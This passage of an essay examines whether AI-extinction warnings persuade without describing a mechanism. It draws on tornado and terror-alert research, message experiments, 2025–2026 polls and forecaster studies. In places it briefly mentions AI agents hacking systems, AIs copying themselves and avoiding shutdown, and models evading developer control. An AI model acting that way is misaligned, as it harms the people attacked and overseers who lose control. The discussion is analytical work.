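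Describing terrible consequences is less reliable. After a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, forecasters began adding descriptions of the expected destruction to their warnings. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues tested such messages in a survey published in 2015. Up to a point, stronger language made people more willing to protect themselves. Past that point, more of them said they would leave home, which can be more dangerous than sheltering there.

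Specific warnings can also turn out wrong. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with a higher rate of false alarms. Anyone who gives a date for a catastrophe also risks having later warnings ignored if the date passes, although people can't learn to ignore a threat as thoroughly from one missed forecast as from years of false alarms.

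The United States government tried vague warnings on a national scale. In March 2002, six months after the 11 September attacks, the Bush administration introduced a colour code for the terrorist threat, from green (low) to red (severe). The national level never fell below yellow. When officials raised it to orange in February 2003, they advised households to keep plastic sheeting and duct tape, and shops sold out of them. Usually the public learned only that the colour had changed. In August 2004, however, officials named financial buildings in New York, Newark and Washington as possible targets.

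Jacob Shapiro and Dara Kay Cohen argued in 2007 that the US Homeland Security Advisory System, which issued color-coded terrorism alerts, had failed because it asked states, companies and citizens to pay for precautions without giving them enough information to judge whether these were worthwhile. Officials had a reason to withhold details, which could have exposed their sources. People who withhold details about AI risk because of information hazards are in a similar position, and they may lose public trust even when their reason is good.

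A review panel concluded in 2009 that the public was at best indifferent to the colour-coded terrorism warnings. In April 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced them with alerts that included a description of the threat, advice for the public and an expiry date. It issued none of these for more than four years, and in December 2015 it added a less specific bulletin for general dangers. So a rule that every warning must be specific can leave officials with no way to mention a threat they take seriously but can't describe.

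Only part of this research applies to AI. People who hear a tornado siren already believe in tornadoes and want to know whether this one is coming their way, but people who hear that AI could kill everyone often doubt that it's possible, and a time or place wouldn't remove that doubt. The advice to tell people what to do seems to transfer better because it doesn't depend on past disasters. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers on frightening messages and found that the messages worked better when they included something the audience could do. In its 22-word statement, the Center for AI Safety calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority" but gives ordinary readers nothing to do.

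### Experiments with warnings about AI

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory showed 350 Americans one of seven articles or videos about AI, 50 people to each. Before and after, it asked how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction within a century. The average estimate rose for all seven. Yudkowsky's TIME article produced the largest rise, at 11 percentage points. Another TIME article, by Otto Barten, the group's founder, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, raised it by about 4.

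Yudkowsky's article hardly mentions a mechanism, so its success is some evidence that a blunt warning can work without one. But the two articles differed in tone and in what they asked for, and with 50 readers each, chance could explain part of the gap. There was no control group, and people who had just read an article about extinction could easily guess what the researchers hoped to see. Trust in the outlet may matter more than content. Over 80% of people who saw items from The Economist, CNN, CNBC or TIME expressed some trust in the outlet, compared with about 58% for Fox News, whose items did least to make people name AI as a possible cause of extinction.

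AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a better comparison, though the group calls its poll small and scrappy. In the main round, in 2024, each participant read either one of ten short arguments for AI risk or a dummy argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Before reading, they put the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or seriously disempower humanity at 24% on average. The real arguments raised that average by about 1.3 points. About 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest didn't change it.

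Participants rated the dummy argument the third most compelling of the eleven, although it was the third worst at raising their estimates. This suggests that much of what such surveys record is noise.

The appeal to expert opinion did worst of all, even though people warning about AI use it constantly. A commenter suggested that this was because it told respondents that experts see a chance of about 5%, which was lower than many respondents had already said. The arguments that did best involved people, such as the one about dangerous tools. Another of these, as *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* puts it, was that people who agree about good outcomes now may, "given much more power, choose outcomes that others would consider catastrophic". Arguments about AI as a new species or a rival agent ranked lower. This fits Nielsen's view that sceptics find misuse by humans easier to believe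 than a rogue superintelligence. But the arguments differed in many ways besides how concrete they were.

An analogy can also worry people without describing any killing. In a pilot study on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wilson gave people a three-minute explainer based on the researcher Ajeya Cotra's analogy of a child who has inherited a huge company and must hire an adult to run it, but can't tell which applicants are honest. Afterwards 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. These self-reports are weak evidence, though, because agreeing is the polite answer.

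In a larger experiment in 2025, with about 10,800 participants, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about harms that AI already causes. Participants worried more about the existing harms throughout.

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people the same year, and the extinction theme did worst in every demographic group. Jobs and children did best. The study asked which subjects would mobilise people politically, rather than what people believe. Someone can accept that AI might kill everyone and still be more likely to go to a meeting about their child's chatbot. Because the messages differed in subject, the result also doesn't show whether a detailed warning about extinction would do better than a vague one.

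Their explanation, that reminders of death make people defensive, is weaker than their data. It relies on terror management theory, which dates from the 1980s. A 21-laboratory project published in 2022 failed to reproduce one of that theory's standard results. Tannenbaum's review found that frightening messages generally work, and it identified no circumstances in which they backfire.

Trippenbach and colleagues also have to account for *The Day After*, the 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, which they count among the films that raised the profile of an issue. President Reagan wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". The researchers respond that people in 1983 knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and that millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. The film gave viewers a detailed story about a weapon they already knew was real. No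 AI scenario has that advantage, though the hacking incidents of 2026 may provide a small part of it.

The most recent test is Kestin and Soares (2026), *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which surveyed people at a Harvard event in March 2026 where Nate Soares spoke about his book. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, raised objections in a conversation of about 35 minutes, followed by a question session. The median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

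The median makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Of the 15 who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, there was no control group, and people who choose to hear a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* aren't typical.

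If the difference between newcomers and experts is real, warnings will persuade fewer people as the argument becomes familiar. Before reading anything, about 12% of participants in the April 2023 study named AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* later reported twice that figure.

No published experiment appears to have given some people an extinction warning that states a mechanism, given others the same warning without the mechanism, and compared how strongly the two groups believed it. Such a comparison would answer sceptics directly.

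### When a detail should change someone's mind

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were a poor way to estimate probabilities, but accepted that a scenario can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. So describing a route to extinction should have the most effect on someone who thinks extinction is impossible because AI has no way to cause it. One sound route would refute that belief, even if the route was unlikely.

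For everyone else, the effect of a new detail depends on what they had already allowed for. Suppose a listener puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 5%, with 2% for routes she can name and 3% for routes nobody has thought of. A speaker then describes a new route with a 1% chance. If it is one of the unknown routes she had allowed for, she should now have 3% for named routes and 2% for unknown ones, and her total should stay at 5%. A second listener, who also has 2% for routes he can name but nothing for unknown ones, should raise his total from 2% to about 3%.

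A detail also deserves more weight if someone could find out that it is wrong. *AI 2027* made a forecast about coding agents that people could check, and it turned out to be wrong. Yudkowsky's mosquito-sized machine is easy to picture, but people could not check it in the same way.

Imagination can make people's beliefs more accurate when there are facts to correct it. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* reports on studies from 2021, led by the psychologist Alyssa Sinclair, that paired facts about the risk of infection with imagined consequences. The aim was to raise or lower people's sense of danger to match the real risk more closely. The method needs a known figure, such as the number of infections in a county, and nobody has one for extinction by AI.

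Someone who only wanted to alarm people could still use all of this research. They would list many routes that are easy to picture, leave out the probability of each, and avoid mentioning objections. Omitting the objections may matter most. When AI Impacts printed counterarguments beneath its arguments in its small first round, 21 people lowered their estimates and only seven raised them, though many of those who lowered theirs said they found the argument fairly compelling. A commenter proposed adding a reply to each counterargument, which would at least have told readers more, but AI Impacts dropped the counterarguments from its main round.

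## Has vagueness made the AI risk case less persuasive?

Most Americans now say in polls that AI might destroy humanity, although the warnings they heard rarely explained how. So vagueness doesn't seem to have stopped the public from listening. But the size of the majority, and sometimes whether there is one, depends on the question pollsters ask.

In October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov (2025) gave 1,770 American adults a list of predictions about AI and asked how likely each was to come true at some point in the future. For "AI will destroy humanity", 20% chose very likely and 34% somewhat likely (53% combined, after rounding). The results show no "not sure" answer. 61% also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least about 14% of the sample must have thought both predictions likely. Those respondents may have had a human attacker in mind, or they may have answered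 each line without comparing it with the others. Either way, they weren't endorsing Coxon's argument, which depends on superintelligence.

The American magazine The Argument found about half that figure among registered voters in early June 2026, as reported in its *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Three more polls came out in the weeks after Coxon's thread. The London firm Public First ran one for Politico, described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September. In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and the pollster Ipsos asked about a range of dangers, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

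| Poll | When | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025; 1,770 adults | How likely it is that AI will destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate |
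| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026; adults | How concerned they are that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | October 2026; adults | How high the risk is that the growth of AI leads to human extinction | 33% high |

The two largest majorities include people who chose a middle answer. In Politico's poll, 26% called the risk moderate, and 35% of Quinnipiac's respondents were only somewhat concerned. Without them, the figures fall to 37% and 38%, close to the 33% who told Ipsos that the risk was high. So about a third of Americans seem strongly worried, and roughly another third seem somewhat worried.

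### Has concern risen or fallen?

YouGov has asked Americans the same question since 2023, so its results can be compared over time. It asks how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults said they were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). That November, the figure was 43% in a sample of 1,989. According to MarketingProfs, it was 36% at the end of 2024. YouGov (2025) then found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June. The later samples had about 1,100 people and a margin of error of around four points, so some of this movement is probably chance.

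Concern therefore seems to have dipped and recovered more than a year before Coxon resigned. The best-known warnings had given little detail since the one-sentence statement of May 2023, so vagueness doesn't explain either change well. At the low point, concern was higher, at 49%, among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. If vagueness mainly put off informed listeners, their concern should have been lower, although not everyone who claims to know a great deal about AI does.

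A commenter in *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that YouGov's question leaves unclear whether people should base their level of concern on how likely they think extinction is or on how bad it would be. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably answer "very concerned". Quinnipiac's question has the same ambiguity.

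YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly moved, from 45% to 44%. Both groups heard much the same warnings, with much the same gaps, so something other than the missing explanation of how AI would kill everyone must account for the difference. The most likely reason is that Donald Trump, a Republican president, has embraced the AI industry and dismissed the danger. Politico's poll found a smaller gap, with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk. Ipsos's October poll found that 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans called the risk of extinction high.

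None of these series measures extinction fears just before and just after Coxon's thread. Quinnipiac comes closest, but it asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026), and was 53% in late September. Neither the summer's hacking incidents nor the uproar over Coxon seems to have changed it, but a person can expect AI to destroy humanity eventually and still find it useful now.

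### Which dangers people find easiest to believe

Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, also found that most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but more worried that people would use AI to harm others.

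These answers are the closest the polls come to showing a loss of credibility. People can easily see how a terrorist might use AI, but those who warn of extinction have had trouble explaining how AI would act alone. In the October Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, which it had done that summer, and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. However, even people who fully understood the argument for extinction should rate hacking as more likely, because it had already happened, so the 40-point gap between hacking and extinction can't show how much of the doubt came from a missing explanation.

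Some people fill in the mechanism themselves. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). He could picture self-driving trucks running on Interstate 35 day and night. He brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", to describe the larger danger.

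Many people also distrust those giving the warnings. In Politico's poll, 26% thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction do it to make their products look more powerful or important, while about half thought they meant it. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A detailed scenario from one of those companies would probably do little to persuade people who think the warnings are marketing, since a frightening story would also be good marketing.

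### Why Coxon's thread spread

Coxon's thread did not include a scenario. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared it with earlier warnings from people who had left AI companies. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", and his post got about a million views in two days. Within two days, Coxon's thread had about 25 times as many views as Leike's post.

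None of the three explained how AI would kill people, so the missing mechanism can't be why one spread and the others didn't. Comparing them also can't tell us whether a mechanism would have helped. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but Leike complained about a company's priorities. Coxon was vague about the steps to extinction but definite about the result and the date, and that kind of detail may make people share a post.

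Lichtenberg gives more weight to what surrounded the thread:

- Evan Hubinger and two other Anthropic safety researchers publicly backed Coxon while still working there.
- The public had turned against the data centres that AI runs on. Polls in February and March 2026 first showed a majority opposed to them, and by September 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought it wasn't a good thing to build them quickly.
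- Popular posts can feed on themselves. The economists' term, from Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it repeated.

Lichtenberg adds that a cascade can carry a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is no evidence that Coxon was more credible than Sharma. It isn't evidence of belief either, because people also read and share what they find ridiculous. *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, published on Josh Marshall's site Talking Points Memo, takes a different view of data centres, treating opposition to them and fear of extinction as two distinct kinds of hostility to AI. That would make the data-centre backlash a weaker explanation, although people who already dislike an industry may be quicker to believe the worst of it.

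Forlini and her editor put more emphasis on the Hugging Face attack, which had given people a real example of AI agents doing something that would be a crime if a human did it. She also noted that Jakob Pachocki, OpenAI's head of research, published his own concerns for humanity in the same week. Two months earlier, according to Lichtenberg, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the American government to support ways of slowing development. By the time Public First polled on 13–15 September, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all called for a slower pace.

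Americans who told pollsters that month that AI might destroy humanity could have been reacting to any of this. The September polls show that a warning without a mechanism can coincide with widespread concern when insiders, recent events and the heads of the companies all support it. They don't show how a vague warning would do without that support, though the earlier comparison with Sharma suggests that it might do badly.

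### Belief without priority

People can tell a pollster that extinction is likely without giving it further thought. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction, or a quarter of all voters, left AI out of their top two. Lakshya Jain, who runs the magazine's political data, argued that the danger stays theoretical until voters see an effect in their own lives.

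Vagueness may hurt the case here, because a voter who can't picture how the disaster would happen has little reason to rank it above rent or healthcare. But a clear mechanism doesn't guarantee attention. When YouGov asked in April 2023 about different ways the human race might end, at least four worried more people than AI did, including nuclear weapons. People know how nuclear weapons kill, yet very few Americans name nuclear war as the issue that decides their vote. Theusch's account of his own position suggests a simpler reason. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", he said of AI.

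The public is much firmer when asked directly about policy. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to carry on. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters in that poll wanted a pause. Quinnipiac found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In the Associated Press poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important that the government keep it under human control.

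None of these people needed an explanation of how AI could cause extinction to reach their view, and their view may not have been about extinction at all. In the same Associated Press poll, about as many people wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority, and someone who fears for their job has good reason to want AI to slow down whether or not it could kill them. A pollster could separate these motives by asking people who support a pause what they want it to prevent.

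### Forecasters who heard the argument at length

The public mostly sees the argument in headlines. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has twice given sceptics much more time to consider it.

Its first study, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023), describes a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier contests, and the rest were mostly specialists in particular risks. They spent months making predictions, explaining them and trying to persuade each other, and could win prizes for doing this well. The organisers counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed at least 10% of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

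| Median estimate, by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI specialists | Specialists' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction as a share of catastrophe | 18% | 25% | 1.4 |

The last row is a rough calculation, since dividing one median by another doesn't give anybody's actual opinion, but it helps to locate the disagreement. If the sceptics mainly doubted that AI could kill the last survivors, the groups should differ most on whether a catastrophe would become extinction. They differed by a factor of only 1.4 on that question, and by 5.6 on whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all. Both groups, including the more worried specialists, thought that most catastrophes would stop short of killing everyone, as RAND's researchers later concluded about nuclear war.

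Few people changed their minds during the tournament. This is evidence against the idea that sceptics only need the argument explained properly, although most of the explaining was in writing and participants had many other risks to consider.

The second study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), removed those distractions. Rosenberg and colleagues had 22 people, half concerned about AI and half sceptical, work for weeks on why they disagreed. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

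Both the sceptics and the concerned group put the chance of AI outperforming people in nearly all economically important fields by 2100 at about 90%. Their estimates for the next thousand years were also surprisingly close, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. The researchers thought much of the disagreement came from different expectations about how the world changes. Sceptics tended to assume it changes slowly, which would leave people time to respond.

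The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was an independent evaluator reporting that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected that finding out whether this had happened would narrow the 20-point gap between them by about one percentage point. That is a small change, but it would come from the kind of evidence sceptics ask for, about one step on the route to catastrophe. Nobody appears to have asked the same 22 people after the summer of 2026 whether the hacking incidents had changed their estimates.

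### What AI researchers give as their reasons

AI researchers are less dismissive than the superforecasters. In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5%. The survey collected better data on respondents' probabilities than on their reasons for doubt.

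In 2022 Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers and put the basic argument to them. Those who resisted it often said that such systems were a long way off, that developers would test them before using them, or that people could switch them off. For the 2025 paper *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 experts and found two broad camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an agent that might escape control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the claim that almost any goal would lead an AI to gather resources and resist shutdown. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

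Field's result could mean that a better explanation would persuade more experts, since many seem never to have heard the argument for why an AI might turn on people. It could equally mean that people who find the subject silly don't read about it. Field surveyed each person only once, so his data can't separate the two explanations. In any case, that argument is about an AI's motive, not how it would kill people.

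Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to a complaint about the mechanism. Their *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that a forecaster can get a trustworthy probability from a record of similar past events or from a well-tested theory. Insurers use the first, and astronomers calculating the risk of an asteroid strike can use both. AI extinction has neither, so in their view the percentages are only feelings with numbers attached. A scenario alone wouldn't satisfy them, because they want evidence for estimating how likely each step is.

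No survey appears to have asked experts who doubt the risk to choose between "nobody has shown me how" and other reasons, such as slow progress, human resilience or confidence in safeguards. In existing studies, the other reasons seem more common. Ng repeatedly complained that he couldn't see a path to human extinction, but he is one well-known sceptic, and he estimated that an AI was ten times less likely to choose that goal than to gain the means to achieve it.

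### The grounds journalists and politicians give

The lack of an explanation of how AI would kill everyone seems to bother journalists more than anyone else, though they often want something other than a mechanism. After a friend who covers the arts asked her about "the impending AI apocalypse", Forlini's main question was what people should do about it, and Coxon had not proposed a law. A careful account of how a pathogen might spread would have left Forlini just as dissatisfied.

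In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Ball (2026) attacks the warnings on different grounds. He was dismayed by how little anyone had questioned where the claims came from. He thinks the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a belief in super-smart men whose inventions are too advanced for anyone else to understand. The real counter-argument, he writes, "is not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". He would probably see a detailed scenario from an AI researcher as another example of that framing.

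American politicians have occasionally pressed for detail. When Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, the senators asked about his worst fears, but the conversation turned to jobs. Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said that the technology could "cause significant harm to the world" and, if it went wrong, could go "quite wrong". The senators were friendly to him despite the lack of detail.

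The objection did more damage in California. In 2024 the legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against disasters such as mass casualties. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had opposed it because she thought it focused on hypothetical existential risks at the expense of demonstrable harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying among other things that regulation should rest on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do. The technology industry had also lobbied hard against the bill, so evidence may not have been the deciding factor. A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which spells out the dangers it covers, including help with making biological weapons and models that evade their developers' control. The law is more specific, but it sets its threshold far below extinction, defining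 a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

Other politicians have acted on very little detail about how a catastrophe would happen. In November 2023, Rishi Sunak's government persuaded 28 countries and the European Union to sign a declaration at Bletchley Park that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and it founded an institute to test them. The declaration didn't describe how such a catastrophe would happen. In September 2026, according to Lichtenberg, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's thread. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence the same month. So far the 2026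 responses are statements and proposals. The British institute is a better example of action because it has staff and a budget, but testing models is much cheaper than stopping them.

| Who | Stated ground for doubting or dismissing the warning | Would a mechanism answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ng | He sees no plausible path to extinction | Yes, if the steps convinced him |
| Eric Xing | Warners offer no chain of physical evidence | Yes, with evidence for each step |
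| Narayanan and Kapoor | No record or tested theory supports the probabilities | Only with evidence for how likely each step is |
| Forlini | No proof of negligence and nothing to act on | Mostly no |
| Ball | The industry has framed the debate | No |
| Zoe Lofgren | The risk is hypothetical and real harms come first | Probably not |
| Donald Trump | The warnings are a "hoax", and slowing down would help China | No |

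The table lists selected prominent people, so the proportions mean little. But Ng, Xing, Narayanan and Kapoor, who ask for a mechanism, are all scientists used to checking an argument step by step. The journalists and politicians mostly object to the speakers, the lack of a remedy or the downsides of acting.

Trump's reasons for dismissing the warnings matter most, because he could do the most about the problem. The Pulse of NH reports that he called the warnings a hoax and then met technology executives, who signed what he described as a constitution for policing themselves. According to the Los Angeles Times, he has also argued that slowing down would give China an advantage. JD Vance, who had read *AI 2027*, gave the same reason in 2025.
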